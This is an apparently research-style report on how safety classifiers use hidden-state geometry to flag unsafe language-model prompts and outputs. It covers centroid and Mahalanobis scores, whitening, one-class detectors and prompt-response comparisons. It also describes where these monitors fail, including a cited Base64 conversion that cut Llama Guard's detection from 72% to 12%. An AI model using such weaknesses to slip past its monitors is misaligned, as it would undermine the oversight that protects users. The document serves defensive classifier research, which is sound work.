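# Geometric features of internal representations in classifiers that detect unsafe language-model outputs

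## Hidden states and the decisions a safety classifier makes

A safety classifier is a program that sorts a language model's prompts or responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Most take text as input, but some use numbers from inside the model. A language model turns every text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in a space of many dimensions. A classifier can use geometric features of these vectors, such as the distance or angle between two of them, or how far one extends along a chosen direction. Researchers have used geometric features to detect harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers, often with high scores, but what the scores mean is less settled. A feature that separates unsafe responses from safe ones in a test may track the harm in the response, but it may equally track the topic of the prompt, the wording, or the model's tendency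 to refuse.

### How text becomes hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as a column of stacked blocks above each token. At the foot of the column the network looks up a starting vector for the token and adds information about its position. The vector then passes up through the blocks, or layers, of which a model may have anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, which transforms the token's own vector. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in, so the vector works as a running total (the "residual stream" of many papers). Leaving out some rescaling, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in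 *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

where $h_t^l$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for token $t$ after layer $l$, and MLP stands for the feedforward step. A response of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 6,400 hidden states, each typically a few thousand numbers long.

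In simplified form, attention is a weighted sum over the tokens up to and including the current one, $a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} x_j$, with larger weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for tokens whose vectors resemble that of token $i$. The limit $j \le i$ means that information flows only forward in models that write from left to right, known as decoders or causal models. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it". The hidden state at "it" cannot yet reflect whether the chicken was too tired or the road too wide.

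The model computes next-token probabilities from the top-layer hidden state of the latest token. The hidden state at the end of a prompt therefore carries information about both the prompt and the coming reply, which is one reason a signal of harm is easy to confuse with a signal of refusal.

### One vector for a whole text

Computing distances and angles requires a single vector for each prompt or response. Pooling produces this vector, which is the text's representation.

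Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that in a causal model, only this token can draw on the whole text. Mean pooling also includes the earlier tokens, which can draw only on a prefix, but it does not rely on one position to represent a long text. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that last-token vectors deteriorate sharply as texts grow longer. In one document-search test on Mistral 7B, averaging scored 45.7 out of 100 and the last token scored 10.7. However, that model had not been specially trained as a text encoder, and Qwen3 Embedding, which was, uses the last token.

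Safety researchers also differ in which tokens they take hidden states from. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, averages the hidden states of the first eight response tokens, reasoning that the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues use the hidden state at a token before the response, either the last token of the user's instruction or the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it. "The representation" at the same layer of the same model can therefore refer to different vectors in different papers.

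A classifier can also use vectors from a separate embedding model, which is built only to turn a text into one vector of fixed size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe the usual training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Closeness between vectors therefore reflects related meaning, so a safe and an unsafe answer on the same subject may well end up close together.

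### Encoding a response with its prompt or alone

The response "Yes, that is perfectly safe" is true if the user asked about mixing flour and water, but dangerous if they asked about mixing bleach and vinegar. An embedding model that receives only the response produces the same vector in both cases, so a classifier that uses only that vector cannot distinguish them. The hidden states of a decoder that has processed the prompt before the response do differ, because attention carries information from the prompt into them.

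Separate encoding computes a function of the response, $g(r)$, and joint encoding computes a function of both texts, $f(p, r)$. Joint encoding still depends on both texts when only the response's tokens are kept, because the prompt has already influenced their vectors. Xu, for example, runs the full conversation through the model and then discards the prompt's tokens, so that the remaining vectors describe the response in context.

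Some outputs look harmless unless they are read with their prompts, which is a practical reason to encode the two jointly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs alone, with a single classifier that evaluates each output together with its prompt. Human testers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the earlier rate.

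Joint hidden states, which encode the prompt and response together, make it harder to tell what a classifier has learned. Suppose all the unsafe responses in a dataset answer harmful prompts and all the safe ones answer ordinary prompts. A classifier can then score almost perfectly by recognising the prompt, so its score doesn't measure whether it can detect unsafe responses. Encoding the response separately stops the classifier from using the prompt directly, but it can still rely on topic because responses repeat the vocabulary of their prompts. Only comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt removes the difference in topic from the data.

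### Four decisions under one name

Papers on "detecting unsafe outputs" address at least four different questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response breaks a stated policy. The answers can differ within a single exchange. For example, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the harmless request "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program. If a company's policy limits its help assistant to three sentences per response, a harmless four-sentence answer to this request would still break the policy.

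| Response | Request harmful? | Refusal? | Response harmful? | Policy violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right command in two sentences | No | No | No | No |
| Gives the right command in ten sentences | No | No | No | Yes |
| Declines in one sentence to assist with violence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the right command, then abuses the user with a slur, in two sentences | No | No | Yes | No |

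The request column is the same in every row, so even a perfect detector of harmful requests would not help choose among these responses. The mistaken refusal has the same harm label as the correct answers. Rao and colleagues built a separate refusal label because harm labels alone cannot be used to measure over-refusal. The more recent *RealGuard* (2026) also reports separate scores for requests, refusals and responses.

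The questions are harder to separate for harmful requests, because a refusal is nearly always harmless and a full answer nearly always harmful. If a dataset contains only those two outcomes, it cannot be used to tell whether a classifier detects harm or refusal. A reply that doesn't refuse is also not necessarily harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that a search for stock refusal phrases had counted as answers, and only 13 of them gave harmful help. Xu accordingly counts a reply to a harmful prompt as harmful compliance only if a text classifier flags it as unsafe and a refusal detector finds no refusal.

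The labels are uncertain. Three annotators judged each item in the WildGuard test set, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses. Refusal is the easiest of the three for people to recognise, which is some reason to expect the same for a classifier.

Policy violations differ from the other categories because the correct label depends on a text outside the response. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered customers by mistake. No standard list of harms includes offering a refund. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) observes that identical actions can deserve different verdicts under different policies. This is a problem for geometric features because the vector of a response embedded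 alone stays the same when the policy changes, while the correct label may change. Even systems that receive the policy as text often make mistakes. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 of them to list every rule that a conversation broke. The best, GPT-5.5, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules modified others.

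The word "compliant" has two meanings in this literature. Work on refusal uses it for a response that does what the user asked. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, reports a "compliance rate" that should be low on harmful prompts and high on harmless ones. Work on policies, including that of Hoover and colleagues, uses it for a response that obeys the rules. When the policy forbids helping with a request, the two meanings are opposites, because a response that complies with the user violates the policy. From here on, this report uses "harmful compliance" for a response that gives the harmful help requested and "in-policy response" for one that obeys the rules.

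### Measuring a classifier

Most classifiers output a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a response counts as flagged. Take 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and a threshold that produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the classifier flags, here 75 of 100, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 75 of 570, or 13%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low, and here it is 0.22. Accuracy is a poor guide when unsafe responses are rare, because this classifier is right 94.8% of the time, while one that never flags anything would be right 99% of the time.

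AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. The counts above are what a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 would give at this threshold if the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width. An impressive AUROC and a precision of 13% thus describe the same classifier. AUROC compares one unsafe response with one safe response, so the rarity of unsafe responses never enters into it. Precision depends on that rarity directly:

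$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unsafe responses, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. If half of the 10,000 responses were unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 94%. Many test sets are balanced in this way, and real traffic is not.

If the operator raises the threshold until only 10 safe responses trigger a flag, precision rises to 69%, but recall drops to 22%. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Its chance level is the share of unsafe examples, here 0.01, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share. For instance, Xu reports an AUROC of 0.960 and an AUPRC of 0.587 on a test with 14 harmful responses and 226 refusals, where the chance AUPRC would be about 0.06.

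Some researchers fix the false-positive rate and then measure what share of harmful prompts a classifier catches. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a text classifier with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86 on harmless prompts that sound harmful caught only 15% to 31% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Mishra and colleagues set each classifier to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Both comparisons are closer than AUROC to the conditions of actual use, where even a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt one in every hundred harmless exchanges.

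### Guard models and linear probes

The standard text-based safety classifier is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The simplest classifier that works on hidden states is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results plus a constant, $w^\top h + b$. A large total means "unsafe". In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) define mean pooling as averaging these totals over all tokens. A projection onto a fixed direction is the same calculation with weights from another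 source, so probes and geometric features are not sharply distinct.

The main reason to read representations is that it takes little computation. The model has already computed its hidden states to write the response, and a probe only has to add them up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against some 8 billion for a guard model with 4 billion parameters. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* measured 50 to 90 milliseconds for guard models and 4 for a probe that shares the model's computation. Developers can also combine the two. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, a probe screened everything and passed about 5.5% of it to a guard model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues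 found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. A more ambitious reason to read representations is that hidden states may hold information that the output does not show. If a model encodes the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues argue, then a classifier could catch a harmful request that the model is about to answer. Mishra and colleagues dispute how much this adds in practice, because classifiers trained on the same examples but given only the prompt's text ranked harm about as well as most of their probes.

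## Distances from a response to known safe and unsafe examples

A classifier can score a new response without the training that a linear probe needs, by measuring the response's distance from a set of labelled examples, called the reference set. Several formulas can compute this score, and they differ mainly in the shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe. All of them also work for prompts, and much of the published evidence comes from prompts.

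### Two centroids and the direction between them

The simplest summary of a reference set is its centroid, the mean of its representations. Let $h$ be the representation of a new response, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ be the centroids of the safe and unsafe examples. The vector from $\mu_S$ to $\mu_U$ is the difference-of-means direction. Projecting $h$ onto it gives a score that grows as the response moves from the safe side towards the unsafe side:

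$$s(h) = (\mu_U - \mu_S)^\top h$$

Strictly, a projection also divides by the length of the direction, but this changes only the scale of the scores and not their order.

A classifier can instead compare the squared distances to the two centroids:

$$\Delta(h) = \lVert h-\mu_S\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_U\rVert^2$$

A positive value means that the response is closer to the unsafe centroid. Each squared distance expands to $h^\top h - 2\mu^\top h + \mu^\top\mu$. The term $h^\top h$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

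$$\Delta(h) = 2(\mu_U-\mu_S)^\top h + \lVert\mu_S\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_U\rVert^2$$

The difference between a response's squared distances to the safe and unsafe centroids is a linear probe, $w^\top h + b$, whose weights are twice the difference-of-means direction. It ranks responses exactly as the projection onto that direction does, so the two scores have the same AUROC. The constant $b$ makes the score zero on the hyperplane halfway between the centroids. The difference between the unsquared distances is zero on the same hyperplane, but it can rank responses differently elsewhere, because the squared version equals the unsquared difference multiplied by the sum of the two distances.

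Both scores work best when the classes differ by a shift in their means and vary about equally in every direction. They fail if unsafe examples lie on both sides of the safe ones. Suppose safe responses cluster around 0 on some axis, and two equally common kinds of unsafe response cluster around −5 and +5. Both centroids are then at 0, so the difference between the means is zero on that axis.

The direction may also represent something other than harm. As a simplified model, suppose that each representation is the sum of a topic vector $t$, a vector $v_{\text{harm}}$ if the response is harmful, a vector $v_{\text{ref}}$ if it is a refusal, and random noise. If no unsafe example is a refusal and a share $\rho$ of the safe ones are, then on average

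$$\mu_U - \mu_S = (\bar t_U - \bar t_S) + v_{\text{harm}} - \rho\, v_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\bar t_U$ and $\bar t_S$ are the average topic vectors of the two sets. Using the same prompts for both sets removes the topic term. The refusal term remains, and it is largest when every safe example is a refusal. The score then separates refusals from answers as well as harmful from harmless, so a harmless answer can look more unsafe than a refusal. Changing the distance formula does not solve this problem, because it comes from the choice of examples.

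### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour scores use the individual examples instead of a centroid. The distance from $h$ to a reference set $R$ is

$$d_k(h, R) = \lVert h - r_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest example in $R$. With two sets, the score can be $d_k(h,S) - d_k(h,U)$. For $k=1$, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, each halfway between a safe example and an unsafe one. With enough examples, these pieces can approximate a boundary of any shape. A nearest-neighbour score would therefore separate the clusters at −5, 0 and +5 that defeat the centroids.

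A nearest-neighbour classifier assumes that close neighbours share a label. This fails if, for example, the only text about explosives in the reference set is a set of bomb-making instructions, which is then the nearest neighbour of a safety leaflet about explosives. Distances can also become less informative in high dimensions. If 4,096 coordinates were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the distances between random pairs of points would typically differ from their average by only about 1%, so the nearest example would be barely nearer than the rest. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the problem milder. The classifier must also store and search the whole reference set.

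### Mahalanobis distance and whitening

Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be routine in one direction and extraordinary in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by scaling the distance from a centroid by how much the reference set varies in each direction:

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of each coordinate's variance and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For example, a reference set might be centred on the origin, with variance 9 on the first axis, variance 1 on the second and no correlation between them. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{9/9} = 1$ and $\sqrt{9/1} = 3$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, and the second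 is three.

Whitening produces the same number by another route. It is a linear transform that gives the reference set zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction. It has the form $y = W(h-\mu)$, with a matrix $W$ chosen so that $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. The squared length, or norm, of the whitened vector is then

$$\lVert y\rVert^2 = (h-\mu)^\top W^\top W (h-\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) = d_M(h)^2$$

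In the example, $W$ divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The two points move to (1, 0) and (0, 3), whose ordinary lengths are 1 and 3.

The assumption behind both versions is that the reference set forms a single bell-shaped cloud, a multivariate Gaussian. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the exact relation. If $G$ is the negative log-likelihood of a point under the fitted Gaussian and $D$ is the number of dimensions, then

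$$d_M^2 = 2G - D\log(2\pi) - \log|\Sigma|$$

The last two terms are the same for every point, so ranking points by Mahalanobis distance also ranks them by how improbable they are. If the safe examples form several separate clusters, their mean may lie in the empty space between the clusters. A response there would have a distance of zero and look safe, even though no safe example resembles it.

### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

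The formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which does not exist when there are too few examples. After the mean is subtracted, $n$ examples span at most $n-1$ directions. The estimated variance in the remaining directions is zero, so inverting the matrix would require dividing by zero. For instance, two reference points at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) give no information about how much safe examples usually vary along the second axis.

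In practice, there are often fewer examples than dimensions. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) fits a whitening transform to at most 80 in-policy examples for each policy category. One of the models it uses, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so the estimated variance is zero in more than 4,000 directions. Even with slightly more examples than dimensions, the estimate tends to make the smallest variances too small, and inverting it then exaggerates any movement in those directions.

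One remedy is to keep only the leading components, the directions in which the reference set varies most. Rachmil and colleagues keep 15. Another is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix, for example by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance. No direction then has zero variance. As $\lambda$ grows, the ranking approaches that of ordinary Euclidean distance. The two-axis example shows what each remedy does to the scores:

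| Point | Euclidean | Full Mahalanobis | Leading axis only | Shrinkage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.12 |

Keeping only the leading axis reverses the order of the two points' distances, because it discards the direction in which the second point is unusual. The norm after partial whitening is therefore no longer the Mahalanobis distance, and a detector that uses it can miss a violation that is unusual only in directions where in-policy responses barely vary. Shrinkage preserves the order in this example but narrows the gap between the two distances.

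The amount of shrinkage can strongly affect detection performance. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests a detector that divides safe examples into clusters and measures distances from the cluster centroids. Its inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of mostly zero values. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.81, depending on the model. With the best of three settings for each of six models, the range was 0.74 to 0.89. Even then, it did worse than two simpler distances on every model of 8 billion parameters or more except Gemma, probably because each cluster's covariance matrix was estimated from only part of the data.

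### Shared and separate covariances

With safe and unsafe reference sets, a classifier can subtract one squared Mahalanobis distance from the other. The shape of the boundary depends on whether the classes share a covariance matrix. If they do, the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels just as $h^\top h$ did before:

$$\Delta_M(h) = 2(\mu_U-\mu_S)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_S^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_S - \mu_U^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_U$$

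The score is still linear in the hidden state, so the boundary stays flat. Only its angle changes, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. Suppose both classes have variances 9 and 1 on the two axes, and the unsafe centroid lies at (3, 1) from the safe one. The plain difference-of-means direction gives the axes weights of 3 and 1. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ changes these to 1/3 and 1. If both classes are Gaussian, this reweighting raises the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84.

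If the noisy first axis represents topic, the correction also makes the score depend less on topic. This works only if topics vary within each class. If all the unsafe examples are about weapons and all the safe ones are about cooking, topic hardly varies within either class, and the correction may even increase the weight given to topic.

With a separate covariance matrix for each class, the terms no longer cancel. The difference contains

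$$h^\top(\Sigma_S^{-1} - \Sigma_U^{-1})h$$

which is quadratic, so the boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola or another curved surface. *TrajGuard* (2026) takes this approach to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, while the model is producing its response. It fits one Gaussian to benign hidden states and another to malicious ones at each selected layer, after reducing the number of dimensions and shrinking the covariances.

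Curved boundaries can separate classes that have the same mean. Suppose that on one axis both classes are centred on 0, with variance 1 for safe responses and 9 for unsafe ones. A linear score separates them poorly, but a response far from 0 in either direction is probably unsafe. Comparing only the distances scaled by each class's variance would label every response except one at exactly 0 as unsafe, because the unsafe class has the larger variance. The Gaussian likelihood corrects for this with the term $\log|\Sigma|$, which moves the boundary to about 1.57 on either side of 0 if both classes are equally common.

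This flexibility requires more data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. Using two separate matrices doubles that total and leaves fewer examples to estimate each one.

### Detectors built from acceptable examples alone

A one-class detector uses only acceptable examples as its reference set and flags anything that lies far from them. Researchers at Anthropic tried this on language models in 2022, borrowing a method from image classification. They computed the mean and covariance of hidden states for prompts from their "helpfulness" data, which were ordinary requests for assistance. They measured how far other prompts lay from that set, including prompts from "harmlessness" data, in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour.

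Their score was a modified Mahalanobis distance. From the usual squared distance, it subtracted a second one computed with the variances alone:

$$s(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) - (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ is $\Sigma$ with all correlations set to zero. The score therefore measures whether a prompt breaks the usual correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, 1) follows the pattern and scores about −0.9. The point (1, −1) is just as far from the mean in Euclidean terms, but it breaks the pattern and scores 8. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, every point scores zero.

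The best AUROC was about 0.85, in the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. Adding 10 harmful prompts as examples raised it to 0.94. With 10 examples, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the larger model without them. These numbers measure how well the score separates two collections of prompts that people wrote for different purposes, so part of the separation could come from subject or style. The test did not involve responses.

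The advantage of a one-class detector is that nobody has to anticipate every kind of harm. Its weakness is that unusual is not the same as unsafe. A poem or a reply in a rare language may lie far from the reference set, and because distance from a single centroid grows in every direction, the score has no way to distinguish these from harm. A two-class detector has the opposite weakness. It compares a response with known harms, so something unlike either reference set can receive an almost neutral score. Three invented responses show the difference:

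| Response | Distance to safe centroid | Distance to unsafe centroid | Safe distance minus unsafe distance | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Familiar kind of harm | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Unlike anything in either set | 20 | 21 | −1 | 20 |

A one-class detector with a threshold of 5 on the distance to the safe centroid would flag the last two responses. A two-class detector with a threshold of zero would flag only the response with the familiar harm. The smaller of the two distances is large only for the unfamiliar response.

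*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses that smaller distance, measured as a Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance, to find new kinds of jailbreak. A prompt far from both centroids triggers further training of the classifier. The work was motivated by a test in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard detected 72% of harmful prompts in plain English but only 12% after conversion to Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. AdaptiveGuard detected unfamiliar jailbreaks with an F1 of 96.1%. However, in addition to safe and unsafe plain-language examples, its training used a separate set of jailbreaks to push such prompts away from ordinary ones.

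To detect violations of company policies, Rachmil and colleagues use in-policy responses generated with GPT-4o as the reference set. They whiten the last-token hidden states and flag new responses whose whitened norm exceeds a threshold. A new policy requires a new reference set, which changes the score even if the response's vector stays the same. The detector also needs some labelled violations, but only to choose the layer and the threshold. It achieves an F1 of up to 86.0%.

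### Prototype moderation

In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But* (2025), Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues developed the two-class approach for prompts. In the first version, a small neural network classified the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Later versions replace the network with latent prototype moderation (LPM), which compares Mahalanobis distances to a safe and an unsafe centroid, or "prototype". The newest version, MLPM, combines scores from several layers and uses a penalty that sets many layer weights to zero.

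With a shared covariance, MLPM needs to store only the weights and constants of a linear rule for each layer, which take up less than a megabyte in total. On Llama 3 8B it added about 0.2 milliseconds to the 40 that the model took to process a 256-token prompt. The table gives the average F1, in percent, over eight sets of prompts, with WildGuardMix as the reference set:

| Model | Euclidean, last layer | Logistic regression | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers (MLPM) |
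|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.17 | 84.51 | 86.25 | 88.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.39 | 84.32 | 84.18 | 87.55 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.61 | 86.82 | 89.44 | 90.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.97 | 84.36 | 85.36 | 85.95 |

Replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raised F1 by 6 to 10 points. Both rules are linear when the two classes share a covariance matrix, so the improvement comes from a better direction and threshold, not a curved boundary. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, performed about as well as the last-layer Mahalanobis rule or slightly worse. Prototype moderation is therefore best understood as a linear probe whose weights come from a formula.

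MLPM's accuracy was close to that of much larger guard models. On the same eight sets, WildGuard averaged 88.93 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.56. MLPM also passed about 99% of ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and coding tasks. The averages somewhat overstate performance, though, because two of the eight sets contain no harmless prompts and so cannot produce false positives. Without those two, the average for Llama 3 8B drops from 88.3 to 84.6. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages and is only 13% harmful, the four models scored between 64 and 77.

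The choice of examples mattered as much as the choice of distance. On Mistral 7B, MLPM averaged 88 with WildGuardMix as the reference set, 80 with a set called Aegis and 76 with ToxicChat. The number of examples mattered less, and Llama 3 8B still reached an F1 of 83 with only 100 examples from WildGuardMix.

These scores apply to prompts, so they do not show whether the method can recognise a harmful response. One experiment does connect the two. Chrabąszcz and colleagues replaced the model's response with a fixed refusal whenever MLPM flagged the prompt, and used WildGuard to count harmful responses to harmful prompts with and without this filter. If the fixed refusal always counts as harmless and other responses stay the same, the reduction gives the share of harmful responses that the filter would have prevented:

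| Model | Harmful responses, no filter | Harmful responses, with filter | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 18.3% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.2% | 15.5% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.8% | 14.6% | 30% |

The Mistral result is evidence that the score does more than predict refusal, because the filter caught most of the prompts that the model would have answered harmfully. The OLMo 2 result is evidence against this. The F1 of 88.5 for OLMo 2 on the same collection of prompts implies a recall of at least 79%, but the filter caught only 30% of the prompts that led to harmful responses. Most of the correct flags must have been for prompts that OLMo 2 already handled safely. The score may partly reflect the model's tendency to refuse, or the prompts that still draw harmful responses from a well-trained model may be the hardest for any classifier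 to recognise.

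## Direct comparisons between a prompt and its response

A classifier can compute a feature from a response and its own prompt, instead of measuring the response's distance to a reference set of other responses. This may help because the same words can be safe after one prompt and dangerous after another. A response also takes its topic from its prompt, so removing the prompt's vector might leave a representation that depends less on topic.

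Researchers have developed these features mainly to detect hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources. They have rarely tested the features on harmful responses.

### Features of a pair of vectors

Let $p$ be the representation of the prompt and $r$ that of the response, both from the same layer of the same model so that their coordinates correspond. The table defines six features, the sixth being the length of the fifth, and gives their values for $p = (2, 0)$ and two possible responses.

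| Feature | Formula | $r = (3, 4)$ | $r = (3, -4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | $p^\top r / (\lVert p\rVert \lVert r\rVert)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Euclidean distance | $\lVert r-p\rVert$ | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Difference vector | $r-p$ | (1, 4) | (1, −4) |
| Elementwise product | $(p_1r_1, p_2r_2, \dots)$ | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Orthogonal residual | $r_\perp = r - \dfrac{p^\top r}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p$ | (0, 4) | (0, −4) |
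| Length of the residual | $\lVert r_\perp\rVert$ | 4 | 4 |

The orthogonal residual is the response vector minus the part that lies along the prompt vector. That part is (3, 0) for both responses here. The residuals have the same length but point in opposite directions. If the second axis represented dangerous instructions at one end and warnings at the other, the residual and the difference vector would separate the two responses, but the cosine and the distance would not.

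More dimensions make the problem worse. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, then

$$\lVert r-p\rVert^2 = \lVert p\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\lVert p\rVert\lVert r\rVert\cos\theta, \qquad \lVert r_\perp\rVert = \lVert r\rVert \sin\theta$$

The cosine, the distance and the residual's length depend only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the residual could point in any direction in a 4,095-dimensional space without changing any of these numbers.

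For the same reason, combining several distances adds little. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) uses a weighted sum of cosine, Euclidean, angular and Jensen–Shannon distances between a question and its answer. If the two vectors have unit length, the first three distances depend only on the angle between them.

The cosine is also sensitive to any component that all the vectors share. Adding (10, 0) to the prompt and both responses raises each cosine from 0.6 to 0.96, although the distances stay the same. The elementwise product depends on the choice of axes. It is identical for the two responses above, but rotating every vector by 45 degrees would make it (−1, 7) for one and (7, −1) for the other.

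A detector can turn the direction of the difference vector into a single score by comparing it with the directions in a reference set. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) scales the difference between answer and question to unit length, then takes its cosine with the average direction for pairs whose answers are known to be well grounded. If that average direction were (0, 1), the two responses in the table would score 0.97 and −0.97.

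### Adding two scores and combining two texts

Even a vector that keeps the direction may not capture how a prompt changes the meaning of a response. A linear probe on the difference vector computes

$$w^\top(r-p) = w^\top r - w^\top p$$

which is one score for the response minus another for the prompt. Changing the prompt shifts the scores of all responses by the same amount.

Consider two prompts, "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?" and "Is it dangerous to mix bleach and vinegar?", and two responses, "Yes" and "No". The dangerous answers are "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Any score $s$ that adds a prompt part and a response part satisfies

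$$s(\text{safe?}, \text{yes}) + s(\text{dangerous?}, \text{no}) = s(\text{safe?}, \text{no}) + s(\text{dangerous?}, \text{yes})$$

The scores of the two dangerous answers add up to the same total as those of the two correct ones, so no threshold can put both dangerous answers above both correct ones. A probe on the two concatenated vectors has the same limitation.

The elementwise product of the prompt and response vectors can represent interactions that an additive score on the separate vectors misses, because each coordinate multiplies a prompt value by a response value. Suppose the prompt asks about something hazardous, and one coordinate is +1 for "safe?" and −1 for "dangerous?" in the prompt, and +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" in the response. The product is +1 for both dangerous answers ("yes" to "safe?" and "no" to "dangerous?") and −1 for both correct ones. A nonlinear classifier can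 also learn such combinations from the separate vectors. If a decoder has processed the prompt before the response, its hidden states may already contain the combination, in which case an additive score can use it.

### Discrepancy between two sets of token states

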